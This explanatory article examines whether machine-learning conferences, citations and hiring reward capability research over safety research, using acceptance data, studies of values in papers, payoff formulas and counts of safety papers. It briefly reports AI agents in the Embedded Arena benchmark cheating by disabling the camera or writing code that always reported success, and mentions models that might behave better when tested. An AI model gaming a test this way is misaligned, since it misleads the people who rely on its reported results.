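# Whether machine-learning conferences, citations and hiring reward AI capability research over safety research

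## How machine-learning papers are reviewed, ranked and turned into careers

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. The three general conferences that matter most for a career are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Each meets once a year and accepts roughly a quarter of submissions. Acceptances, citations, high benchmark scores and awards help researchers win jobs and grants. Some researchers argue that this system draws people toward making AI more capable and away from making it safe. Others think safety work now does well under it, or that large companies' money and computing power determine what people study, regardless of what the conferences do.

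Computer science has long treated the conference paper as the main publication, and machine learning inherited this practice. In most sciences, a conference talk is only a preview of the journal article. The usual justification for relying on conferences is speed, since a journal may send a paper through rounds of revision for a year or more, while a conference has one deadline and one decision. ICLR set the full-paper deadline for its 2027 meeting at 25 September 2026. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) reports that 40,458 papers already had public reviewer ratings six weeks later.

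Journals take papers all year round, but their authors want a place at the conference too. NeurIPS (2026) included 88 papers from three journals in its December meeting to give them "increased visibility". Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, counted 7,896 papers in the conference's own main track. They also note that the first meeting, in 1987, drew about 600 scientists and had 90 papers in its proceedings, while the 2026 meeting drew about 35,000 people to Sydney, Paris and Atlanta. In July, ICML (2026) sold out its in-person registration for the first time. Researchers can still get the publication their careers need without attending. In *What’s New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, the conference's chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), let researchers with accepted papers stay at home and keep the publication, though they lose the poster or talk.

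### From submission to award

ICLR publishes more of its reviewing records than most conferences. Authors submit an abstract a week before the full paper, and reviewers do not see the authors' names. The chairs first reject papers that break the rules, a step known as desk rejection. ICLR (2026) removed 779 of 19,525 submissions this way, some because they cited publications that do not exist.

Software then matches the paper to three or four reviewers, many of whom have their own papers in the same round. (ICML requires authors to nominate a qualified reviewer for every paper.) Each reviewer writes a report and rates the paper. From 2023 to 2025 ICLR's scale had six values: 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. A 5 meant just below the acceptance threshold, a 6 just above it, and an 8 a clear accept. By 2025 six in ten ratings were a 5 or a 6, so the typical paper was close enough to the threshold that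 a disagreement between two reviewers can decide whether it is accepted. For 2027 ICLR cut the scale to four levels. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) estimates that reviewing for NeurIPS 2026 alone would take about 184,000 hours of expert time, assuming two hours for a proper review.

Many authors withdraw their papers after seeing the ratings. They withdrew 5,042 papers from ICLR 2026. Arbuzov and colleagues found that in the previous year, authors withdrew 56% of the lowest-scoring tenth of papers and 0.5% of the top tenth.

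The student and the supervisor keep their paper under review and write a reply to the reviewers, called a rebuttal. The 2026 round is a poor guide to this stage because someone scraped and released the names of authors and reviewers in the middle of the discussion, and the chairs reset every score to its earlier value. In 2025, among papers that reached a decision, reviewers left 69% of ratings unchanged, raised 30% and lowered 1.5%. These changes matter most when a paper has a single low rating well below the others. Reviewers raised that rating in about half of such cases, and the chairs accepted 53% of the papers where it rose, against 19% of those where it did not. Good rebuttals may not explain the whole gap, because it is unclear from the records whether a raised score influenced the decision or followed it. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*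 (2025), written by the NeurIPS chairs, describes reviewers at their conference who raised scores just to end the back-and-forth, and then stayed silent or critical in the private discussion.

That private discussion is with the area chair, a senior reviewer who weighs the reviews, without simply averaging the scores, and recommends acceptance or rejection. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) tells area chairs that their judgment "largely determines our program". NeurIPS 2025 had 1,663 area chairs for 21,575 papers, or about 13 papers each, with 199 senior area chairs and the program chairs above them. The program chairs often accepted papers that an area chair defended against the reviewers, and they rejected some highly rated papers after an area chair found a serious flaw that the reviewers had missed. The share of papers that one area chair recommends can also be far from the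 conference average. In *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, leimao reports recommending one paper out of 16.

Most accepted papers become posters. An author stands beside a large printed summary for a few hours and talks to whoever stops. A spotlight is a poster selected for special recognition, and an oral is a short talk to an audience. NeurIPS 2025 had 4,525 posters, 688 spotlights and 77 orals (RIKEN AIP, 2025), so about one submission in 280 became an oral. ICLR had more orals, with 224 in 2026 (ICLR, *2026 Fact Sheet*, 2026).

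Awards are the last stage of the review process. For its 2026 main-track awards, NeurIPS started with about 85 candidates, roughly 15 nominated by area chairs and about 70 others with high reviewer scores (NeurIPS, 2026). The program chairs cut the list to 14 by vote, heard each paper's area chair argue for it, and chose four best papers and two runners-up.

The totals for the most recent rounds are as follows.

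| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 30,709 | 7,896 | 25.7% |
| ICLR 2027 | 40,458 with public ratings in early November 2026 | no decisions yet | – |

The ICML row uses the conference's own fact sheet. RIKEN AIP (2026) gives slightly smaller counts, 6,352 of 23,918, and the same rate. The ICLR 2027 number excludes papers already withdrawn, so the total number of submissions is higher.

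An acceptance rate also depends on which submissions it counts. ICLR accepted 27.4% of all valid submissions, but 38.9% of the 13,763 papers that received a decision. The choice of base can matter when comparing two kinds of paper. If researchers withdraw one kind more readily after a bad first round of reviews, a comparison of decided papers alone will miss that difference.

### From acceptance to career

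Arbuzov and colleagues assume in their ICLR paper that hiring committees, funders and promotion panels treat an acceptance as evidence of a good paper. They offer no measurements of this, but few people in the field would dispute it. A committee with two hundred applicants cannot read all their papers, but it can count the NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR papers on each CV. Institutions also count acceptances. RIKEN AIP, a Japanese research centre for AI, announced 46 papers at NeurIPS 2025 and 43 at ICML 2026, and gave the conference's acceptance rate both times.

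Citations take longer to accumulate than acceptances because other researchers first have to read the paper, use it and publish their own work. Most authors post their papers online before review, so a rejected paper can still gather citations, though an oral presentation or an award brings readers that a poster does not. Prizes for lasting influence can take a decade. In 2026 ICLR gave its Test of Time awards to two papers from its 2016 meeting, one on generating images and one on controlling simulated robots. A doctoral student who needs a job in two years cannot wait for that kind of recognition, which is a large part of why acceptances matter so much early in a career.

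Success also makes later success easier. Conferences draw their reviewers from people who have already published, and for 2027 ICLR limits how many papers newcomers may submit without a previously published co-author. ICLR found that about a fifth of its 2026 submissions had no author on the program committee. The chairs desk-rejected a quarter of these, and those that went to full review were accepted at about half the rate of papers with a committee member among the authors. They may simply have been weaker papers, but the gap is big enough to distort other comparisons. If safety research draws in more newcomers than the rest of machine learning does, its papers could have a lower acceptance rate even if no reviewer was biased against the topic.

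### Capability research and safety research

Capability research aims mainly to make AI systems better at tasks, or cheaper to train and run. Safety research aims mainly to find, prevent or reduce harmful behaviour by AI systems. Much machine-learning research does neither, such as a proof about how many examples an algorithm needs or a method for counting animals in camera-trap photographs. Many other papers partly fit both definitions, which makes them hard to classify.

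ICLR gave an honourable mention in 2026 to *The Polar Express*, by Noah Amsel and three co-authors. They found a fast way to do one matrix calculation inside Muon, an algorithm for training neural networks. A small language model trained with their method predicted text better than one trained with rival methods. This is clearly capability research, but a team training a model to catch dangerous requests can also use Muon and benefit from the improvement.

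Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained network. Two networks can solve the same task while organising information differently inside, and common measures of similarity can miss the difference. In one of the best papers at NeurIPS 2026, Alex Cayco-Gajic and Arthur Pellegrino compare distances along the curved surface on which a network's internal states lie. Their measure can tell apart computations that networks learned under different training. People who worry about AI often count interpretability as safety research, since a tool like this might one day help to distinguish a model that behaves well for good reasons from one that only appears to. NeurIPS does not mention harm in its summary of the paper. The paper is therefore safety research by topic, though safety is probably not its main aim.

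Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI presented *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* at NeurIPS in 2022. People ranked a model's answers from best to worst, a second model learned to predict those rankings, and the researchers then trained the first model to produce answers that the second would score highly. People preferred the answers of the resulting model, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The new models also gave more truthful answers and fewer toxic ones. The researchers described this as alignment, or work on getting a system to do what people intend. OpenAI also used the method to train ChatGPT. The test of main aim can't classify this paper as either safety or capability research, because a model that does what its user asks is both safer in one respect and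 a much better product.

One paper can also report both capability and safety results. Sokolov and Kogan describe *Embedded Arena*, a NeurIPS 2026 paper that tests how well AI agents can fit vision models onto tiny chips. The best agent beat a human expert on one chip, but some agents cheated by switching off the camera or writing code that always reported success. That cheating would interest a safety researcher, but a count of papers by title would not include it.

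Classifying papers by keyword will give a different total of safety papers from classifying them by their authors' aims, even if both counts are accurate. Any figure for the amount or success of safety research therefore needs an accompanying definition of safety research.

### Three questions to keep apart

People who argue about whether the system is biased are often arguing about different things:

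1. Do conferences accept safety papers less often than capability papers?
2. Does an accepted safety paper earn its authors less, in citations, awards, jobs or grants?
3. Do these rewards change what researchers choose to study?

A researcher who cared only about career would pick the project with the highest *p* × *v* / *c*, where *p* is the chance that the project ends in an acceptance, *v* is what the acceptance is worth to the researcher, and *c* is the months of work it takes. Acceptance rates are evidence about *p*, while citations, prizes and job offers are evidence about *v*. We can't tell from these measures whether anyone chooses projects this way.

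Capability research can be better rewarded even if reviewers and employers are unbiased. Suppose both kinds of paper have a 25% chance of acceptance and employers value them equally, but a safety project takes eight months and a capability project takes four. Safety researchers would then average half as many accepted papers per month of work. Reviewers can also be biased against safety papers without the acceptance rates showing it. If researchers know about the bias, only those with unusually strong safety projects will submit, and the rates may be equal as a result, so equal rates are weak evidence that the system is neutral. A difference in rates wouldn't prove bias either, because papers without a committee member among their authors already do much worse, and that could explain the difference.

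The hardest question to answer is whether career rewards affect what researchers choose to study. It also matters most for whether the system steers the field. Topics can shift quickly. Sokolov and Kogan found that between ICLR in April 2026 and NeurIPS in December, the share of papers on coding agents more than doubled. So did the share on code for graphics chips, though only from 6 papers to 22. Work on chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step, lost about 40% of its share. Some of this may only reflect the two conferences attracting different researchers. The rest could come from career rewards, better tools, company money or curiosity, and topic counts cannot separate these causes. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), which models research and peer review as a game in which each adapts to the other, calls such feedback plausible but rates the evidence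 for its parts as uneven. Better evidence would have to come from a case where the rewards changed but the money and tools did not, or from researchers who can say which project they dropped and why.

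## The argument that the reward system favours capability research

The argument that the reward system favours capability research has four steps:

1. Careers in machine learning depend on accepted papers and citations.
2. Researchers can easily measure a gain in performance and compare it with earlier results.
3. A gain in safety is harder to show.
4. Researchers respond to rewards, so some who would otherwise have worked on safety work on performance.

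Hardly anyone disputes the argument's premise that careers depend on publications, though the rest of the argument is more open to doubt. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri et al., 2021) calls acceptance at NeurIPS or ICML "a valuable commodity used to evaluate researchers".

### Why performance is easier to show than safety

A capability team can train a model, run it on a benchmark, adjust the training and try again, with a clear score each time. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment researchers mostly lack this loop. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model will do something harmful once people rely on it, but they can't safely test this by putting it in a position to do serious harm. So they study stand-ins, such as tests of honesty, signals from inside the network, or experiments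 on weaker models. Experts can reasonably disagree about how far the results carry over to the real case. Bowkis and colleagues are mainly worried about AI agents doing alignment research, but a human author has the same problem when a reviewer asks what a result proves.

Safety claims can also need far more evidence than capability claims. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that capability researchers show what a system can do, while alignment researchers have to show what nobody can make it do. For example, about 1,100 questions per model are usually enough to distinguish a model that answers 80% of questions correctly from one that answers 75%. Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Even that assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave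 better when someone is testing it.

Still, it is easy to overstate how much this holds back safety papers, because some safety problems can also be scored. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) deals with ten kinds of alignment failure that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure. The paper concedes that these measurements are only proxies for how a model behaves in deployment, and that its results may not carry over to more open-ended research. But a proxy may be enough for a researcher who needs a publication. If researchers choose problems with measurable results, some of them will choose safety problems of this kind.

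Proving a system safe is also much harder than publishing a paper about safety. In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers for signs of rigour. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, and only four reported worst-case or adversarial results. The sample was tiny, and one person did all the coding. But these authors evidently wrote up their work without the evidence that Navaie thinks a safety claim needs. If reviewers accept ordinary evidence, the difficulty of proving safety does little to stop authors from publishing.

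Reviewers' expectations also differ between fields. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) interviewed computer scientists about how they use leaderboards. All three researchers in natural language processing said that reviewers expect a comparison with the state of the art. Researchers in human-computer interaction felt no such pressure, and neither did those in systems and privacy, where reviewers look for proofs and guaranteed limits on how much private information can leak. These are very few people, but the privacy example is relevant to safety because both fields try to prevent harm. Privacy researchers have agreed on a standard of evidence that doesn't depend on a leaderboard, and safety researchers might be able to do the same for some problems.

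Other papers assert that this pressure exists but don't measure it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), on artificial general intelligence, refers to "strong professional incentives" to chase top benchmark scores. *Position* (2026), which argues that ideas should be at the centre of machine-learning research, says these incentives favour results that take a lot of data and computing power over small, sharp experiments. This bias towards scale would hurt clever, small-scale work on capabilities about as much as similar work on safety.

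### What highly cited papers praise

The study by Birhane and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to find out what machine-learning researchers value. The team examined the 100 most cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, using citation counts from Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers. They chose years a decade apart to avoid mistaking a passing fashion for a lasting value. They chose highly cited papers because these reflect and shape what the community cares about, and conference papers because the page limit forces authors to decide what to emphasise.

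Six researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper, more than 3,500 sentences in all. For every sentence they noted which values it expressed, where a value is any property that the authors treat as desirable in machine-learning research. A claim that a method "greatly outperforms the current state of the art" counts as performance, for example. They started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature, tried the list on ten random papers, and added new values as they met them. By the end they were checking each sentence against 75 values. They then merged some that overlapped, such as accuracy and performance, and reported 59. The most frequent were:

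| Value | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalization (working on new data or tasks) | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons, although the team looked for them. Efficiency mostly meant being able to train larger models or use more data. Of the papers that cited efficiency as a benefit, only 15% cited needing few resources.

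The team also rated how each paper justified its project. In 68% of papers the authors mentioned no social need at all. Another 17% named one without explaining how the work would help, 11% gave some explanation, and 4% gave a rigorous one. So 15% justified a link to a social need to some degree. On possible harms the result was starker: 98 papers had nothing, one mentioned that harm was possible, and one discussed it. The silent papers included work on face-swapping, video synthesis and identifying people in images. (The team also recorded employers and funders, and found growing ties to large technology companies.)

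Pairs of annotators worked separately on 40% of the papers. They agreed on 87% of their judgements about values, but most values are absent from most sentences, so much of that agreement would be expected by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.45 for the values in each paper, and 0.60 and 0.79 for the ratings of social need and harm. They agreed well on which values were more common, so the ranking is more reliable than any single percentage in the table.

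The study supports the argument about rewards less than people sometimes assume, because it has no comparison group. Every paper in it had already been accepted and heavily cited. Testing whether reviewers reward performance would also require looking at rejected papers, whose authors probably praise performance just as often. If 96% of rejected papers also contain such praise, then including it does not improve a paper's chances of acceptance.

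Performance is also different from capability. Some of the annotated sentences come from papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. One of these papers reports a defence with "state-of-the-art performance on a range of benchmarks". That is safety research under many definitions, but it still counts towards the 96%. We can't determine from the study what share of the papers were capability research, because the team didn't classify them that way.

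What authors write can also differ from what they care about. Birhane and colleagues accept that authors write to win over reviewers, so the text shows what authors believe the community values. Bhatt, August and Antoniak (2025), in *Research Borderlands*, interviewed ten senior researchers who publish in more than one field, and nine said that they reframe a paper's contributions for each community. One said that a paper with the same results is "way more likely" to be accepted if it is written the right way. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) includes similar accounts from people who apply AI to social problems. One had to relegate fieldwork to an "applications" section early in their career to improve the odds of acceptance. Another added trivial theorems to satisfy traditionally minded reviewers.

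These stories suggest that the papers understate their authors' social motives. They also show researchers responding to what they think reviewers want, which is a premise of the argument about rewards. But changing an introduction is much easier than changing a project, and researchers who can satisfy reviewers with a new introduction may not have to change the project. The better evidence in the same interviews is that academics put social-impact projects aside in favour of "easily publishable" work. This evidence isn't specifically about safety research, and people who chose to work on social problems may be unusually frustrated with academic rewards.

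The sample is also old. Its newest papers are from 2019, the year before NeurIPS began asking authors for impact statements, so the 98% figure for harms is probably the result least likely to hold today.

### Studies that extend the work

Several studies look at more papers, though none compares accepted papers with rejected ones. Birhane and colleagues made a first attempt by training simple text classifiers on their annotations and running them on all NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008 to 2020. The values ranked in broadly the same order as in the highly cited sample. If that is right, accepted papers in general emphasise performance, and citations may not add much to that emphasis. However, most of the classifiers were poor, and the team urges scepticism about the results. The classifiers for performance, accuracy and state of the art worked better, and the team used them to show that such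 language has gradually become more common at NeurIPS since 1987.

*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) compares 32 subfields. It reduces the list to ten values and uses telltale words to detect them in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Authors in AI-related fields such as computer vision stress performance, generalizability and novelty. But authors in computer architecture and operating systems also stress performance, along with efficiency. Authors in human-computer interaction and the ethics of computing are less likely to mention novelty or efficiency and more likely to mention openness.

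So the emphasis on performance isn't peculiar to machine learning. Engineers may write this way because they build things that are supposed to work well, whatever their conferences reward. Or these other fields may have the same kind of reward system. Jiang and colleagues plan a comparison with citations and funding, and a comparison like that would help to separate the two explanations.

Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, analysed 101,919 AI papers, not only famous ones, that researchers posted to a preprint server between 2014 and 2024, whether or not a conference had accepted them. They used a language model to extract each paper's main research question and a classifier to decide whether it was "societal", a label that covers fairness, safety and privacy but also healthcare, misinformation and the environment. About 12% of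 the papers had a societal question. This figure and the 15% of Birhane and colleagues measure different things, because a paper can justify a link to a social need without having a societal research question.

Markus and colleagues found no clear trend in societal content over the decade. This is evidence against career rewards driving people away from social questions more and more strongly, which would be expected to cause a decline, but it is consistent with a constant pressure. Of the papers by teams of only computer scientists, 8% had a societal question, compared with 35% for teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars. Yet the computer scientists' share of all societal sentences rose from 49% in 2014 to 71% in 2024, so the rewards didn't stop them from doing relatively more of this work.

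*Examining Axiological Assumptions in Machine Learning Publications* (Malhotra, 2025) appears to replicate the study by Birhane and colleagues but should not be counted as a replication. It reports on 100 highly cited papers from the same two conferences and the same four years, and it does not cite their study. Its percentages for social need and harm, its 87% agreement and its score of 0.45 are all identical to theirs. Two independent teams would be very unlikely to match so exactly.

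### Choosing a test means choosing values

In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2019) question an assumption behind the argument so far, that everyone knows what a gain in performance is. Researchers usually explain the success of a new kind of model by saying that it did better on the tests. Dotan and Milli argue that someone first had to decide which tests matter, and that this decision favours some kinds of model over others. Dotan later co-wrote the study of 100 papers.

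Their example is ImageNet, a contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2012 only one entry used deep learning, the method of training neural networks with many layers. Its error rate was 16.4%, about ten percentage points below the runner-up's. By 2014 nearly every entry used deep learning, and the method was spreading far beyond the contest. But one laboratory's deep-learning models had already won four computer-vision contests in the year and a half before the 2012 result, and those wins had far less effect. Deep learning was also weaker than other methods at causal and logical reasoning, but few people saw that as a reason to abandon it.

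Dotan and Milli think size was an important part of what made ImageNet special. The better-established contest of the time had 20 categories and about 20,000 images in 2010, while ImageNet had nearly 1.5 million images. Deep learning needs a great deal of data and computing power, so a huge contest showed it at its best. If one model is better when it learns from a thousand examples and another when it learns from a million, ranking them requires deciding how much data the test should provide.

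Tests with huge datasets and powerful computers favour organisations that can afford both. They also give people a reason to collect more personal data and use more energy. Ranking models by accuracy alone gives simpler models, such as decision trees, no credit for usually being easier to inspect. It can also neglect safety, because the system with the higher average accuracy may be the one that occasionally fails in a dangerous way, and researchers may still count its win as progress.

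The argument is convincing, but it doesn't show that the field chose badly or that career rewards drove the choice. A defender of ImageNet could say that the focus on scale was justified, since deep learning went on to do well in language and other areas. That is a good answer to anyone who doubted that the method would generalise, but not to someone who cares more about privacy than accuracy, because the evidence of success is greater accuracy. Safety benchmarks have the same problem, since someone has to decide which harms they cover.

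### Expected reward per month

The last step, from rewards to choices, has a long history in economics. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* draws on work from 1991 by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom: if people earn rewards for the measurable part of a job, they shift effort away from the parts that are hard to measure. Adding the value of citations to the earlier formula for choosing a project shows how this could work in research:

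expected reward per month = *p* × (*v* + *k*) / *c*

As before, *p* is the chance of acceptance, *v* the value of acceptance and *c* the months of work, while *k* is the value of the citations the paper later receives. The numbers in this table are invented, with the value of an accepted paper set at 100 points.

| Project | *p* | *v* | *k* | *c* | Reward per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 25% | 100 | 40 | 4 | 8.75 |
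| Safety, slower | 25% | 100 | 40 | 6 | 5.83 |
| Safety, slower but cited far more | 25% | 100 | 110 | 6 | 8.75 |
| Safety, equally fast and cited somewhat more | 25% | 100 | 60 | 4 | 10.00 |

When acceptance rates are equal, *p* cancels out and the comparison depends only on (*v* + *k*) / *c*. A safety project still loses if it is slower and earns no more. But it wins if it is equally fast and attracts more citations, or if it earns as much in less time. A safety project could be quicker when the team tests existing models for some harmful behaviour instead of training its own.

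To break even, a safety project that takes 50% longer has to be worth 50% more in total. Since most of the value here comes from the acceptance itself, citations would have to rise from 40 points to 110, or the acceptance rate would have to be 37.5%. A higher citation average for safety papers is therefore evidence against the argument, but a modest advantage would not make up for much slower work. None of the studies above measured how long either kind of project takes, and those figures could easily decide whether the argument holds.

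A student who is about to look for a job can't wait for citations to accumulate and needs at least one acceptance soon. In twelve months, the student can complete three of the capability projects or two of the slower safety projects. If each project has an independent 25% chance of acceptance, the chance of at least one acceptance is 58% for capability and 44% for safety.

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* uses a similar formula, in which the author's payoff is the chance of acceptance times its benefit, minus the cost of the work. It compares research aimed at acceptance with more exploratory research, and safety papers can be of either kind. It argues that authors may prefer acceptance-oriented research even when careful reviewers prefer exploratory research. For example, if acceptance is worth 100 points, exploratory work with a 30% chance of acceptance and a cost of 20 has a payoff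 of 10, while acceptance-oriented work with a 25% chance and a cost of 10 has a payoff of 15 (these numbers are also invented). The author then does better by writing the kind of paper that reviewers like less.

Formulas like these leave out a lot, including resubmission to other conferences and the many people who choose a topic because they find it interesting or important. Averages can also mislead an individual. One researcher interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* complained of lacking the resources of someone at Google, and said that reviewers sometimes ask why authors didn't use larger models. Another looks for areas that the leaderboards cover badly, because that is where new research comes from. For people in their position, *p* may be well below average on a popular capability benchmark, and a neglected safety problem could be the better career move.

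## The argument that safety research is already well rewarded

People who think safety research is already well rewarded have good evidence that safety papers get a fair number of citations and are no longer rare at the main conferences. The opposite would be expected if career rewards pushed researchers away from safety. Supporters of this view can add that most of the new safety papers come from researchers with no visible connection to the organisations that exist to support such work.

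The citation figures come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University group that tracks research by subject across hundreds of millions of articles. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, the average safety article from 2018 to 2023 had 28 citations, while the average AI article had 16. Safety made up about 2% of AI research in those years, or some 45,000 articles. ETO's previous release, *The state of global AI safety research*, covered 2017 to 2022 and showed a wider gap, with an average of 33 citations for safety articles and 16 for AI articles.

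ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* introduces the newest data, which cover 2019 to 2024 and allow comparisons within countries. American safety articles averaged 48.1 citations, compared with 33.9 for American AI articles. For China, the averages were 35.5 and 22.3. Safety articles also averaged more citations in the other seven countries that appear in both of ETO's main tables, though only by about a tenth in Britain.

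### Safety's share of the main conferences

A census published in 2026 covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as AI safety, truthfulness, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The safety category was for work on the most advanced systems and on misalignment, where a system pursues something other than what people intended. The model placed 2,328 papers in that category, or 4.2% of the total.

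| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The share rose about 25-fold, but it started from nine papers, so the figures for later years are more reliable. It rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 8.3% in 2026, while the conferences were growing fast.

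A second count gives similar results. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified 69,290 accepted papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while the share for AI ethics stayed between 5% and 7%. To check the method, Silva compared the classifications with those of a model from a different company. They matched on 98% of the first-stage decisions about whether to keep a paper as possible safety or ethics research. Agreement was lower on whether safety or ethics was a main goal of the paper, with a score of 0.46 after correcting for chance. Both counts relied on DeepSeek models and similar definitions of safety, so they may share some errors.

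Both also depend on what authors write in their abstracts. The interviews by Bhatt and colleagues showed that researchers reframe the same results for different audiences, so part of the rise could be ordinary work newly described as safety research. If so, actual safety research has grown less than it appears to have. But the reframing would also suggest that authors now expect a safety framing to help them, which would be surprising if safety work were penalized.

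The census also searched the first page and acknowledgements of each safety paper for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and a language model checked every match. The list included large AI companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a tie. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available full text did (16%). Papers without such ties therefore account for about 85% of the growth. The search missed perhaps a tenth of the affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%.

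This may be the best evidence for the view that safety research is well rewarded. A researcher on a grant from a safety funder can ignore what reviewers and hiring committees want, at least for a while, but a doctoral student in an ordinary university group mostly can't. If hundreds of safety papers a year come from people in the student's position, writing them is probably at least an acceptable way to build a career. However, researchers with no tie to a listed organisation may still have a special reason to work on safety. A student's supervisor may have government money for it, or a company that isn't on the list may want to prevent its chatbot from giving customers offensive replies.

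Corm (2026), a newcomer to the field, formed a similar impression after building a database of nearly 4,000 safety papers with the help of an AI model (*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*). Corm thinks that most of the papers come from people "playing the university/academic game", in which novel papers bring citations, citations bring reputation, and reputation brings good jobs. This is one person's guess about other people's motives, but the complaint only makes sense if safety papers do bring those rewards.

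### Why 2% and 8.3% can both be right

ETO's 2% and the census's 8.3% look like rival answers to one question, but they describe different years, venues and kinds of research.

The biggest reason the two figures differ is that they cover different years. ETO's 2% is for 2018 to 2023, while the census's 8.3% is for 2026 alone. The census's rows for 2019 to 2023 add up to 215 safety papers out of 22,661, or 0.9%, which is lower than ETO's share for nearly the same period. ETO's share has also risen since then, and its newest tables imply about 56,000 safety articles out of roughly 1.85 million on AI, or 3%.

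ETO also covers far more than three conferences. It counts AI research from every field, including journal articles, preprints and papers from other conferences, if the title or abstract is in English. About a tenth of this research applies AI to medicine, and a paper on reading X-rays would rarely appear at ICML.

However, ETO's definition of safety research is broader than the census's. ETO defines it as work to ensure that AI systems do their intended job "with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. This includes robustness (whether a system still works on unusual or hostile inputs), explainability, unwanted bias, and how well AI systems work with people. The census put explainability, reliability and fairness in other classes, so it would not count a paper on why a credit-scoring model rejected an applicant as safety research, though ETO would.

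Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used yet another definition of safety research. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to filter the matches. This left 2,874 papers that matched only safety keywords, or 2.8% of the total, and 609 that matched both lists. Their collection included workshop papers but no NeurIPS or ICML papers from 2025, when safety's share was highest.

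These counts measure how much safety research exists, so they can't show how much there would be if the rewards were different. A field could grow from 0.3% to 8.3% even if it would have reached 12% with better rewards.

### From citations to rewards

Citations are closer to a reward, since employers and funders look at them. ETO's average covers 45,000 articles, so a few famous papers can't change it much. It would take about 90 papers with 6,000 citations each to lift it from 16 to 28. Older safety research did have a few papers with far more citations than the rest, but the two examples here predate ETO's figures. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, found that one 2014 paper on visualising image-recognition networks had more than twice as many citations as any other interpretability paper in their data. A 2015 paper on adversarial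 examples had more than 6,000.

ETO's newest tables make a more direct test possible, because they also give figures for the top-cited articles, the tenth with the most citations from each year. Subtracting these leaves an average for everything else. Seven countries appear in all the tables needed for the calculation:

| Country | Safety, all articles | AI, all articles | Safety, without top-cited | AI, without top-cited |
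|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 48.1 | 33.9 | 17.9 | 10.5 |
| China | 35.5 | 22.3 | 14.2 | 8.5 |
| United Kingdom | 37.8 | 34.2 | 15.9 | 10.9 |
| Germany | 32.3 | 27.1 | 14.7 | 9.9 |
| Canada | 39.8 | 30.0 | 15.6 | 10.5 |
| Italy | 25.5 | 22.5 | 14.2 | 10.5 |
| India | 13.0 | 11.4 | 6.3 | 5.9 |

After the subtraction, safety articles still lead in every country, and their proportional lead is larger than before everywhere except India. The comparison is fairest for China, where the subtraction removes 13% to 14% of the articles in each group. In the other countries it removes a larger share of AI articles than of safety articles, which exaggerates the gap somewhat. Even so, famous papers don't seem to explain why safety articles do better.

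Differences in age should put safety articles at a disadvantage in citation counts. They are newer on average, because the field has grown faster, so they have had less time to be cited. In China, for example, safety output grew 365% from 2019 to 2024, while AI output grew 119%. But this fast growth may also have helped early safety papers. If three times as many people now work on a topic, each early paper on it has about three times as many later papers that might cite it. Papers published after the growth slows will benefit less.

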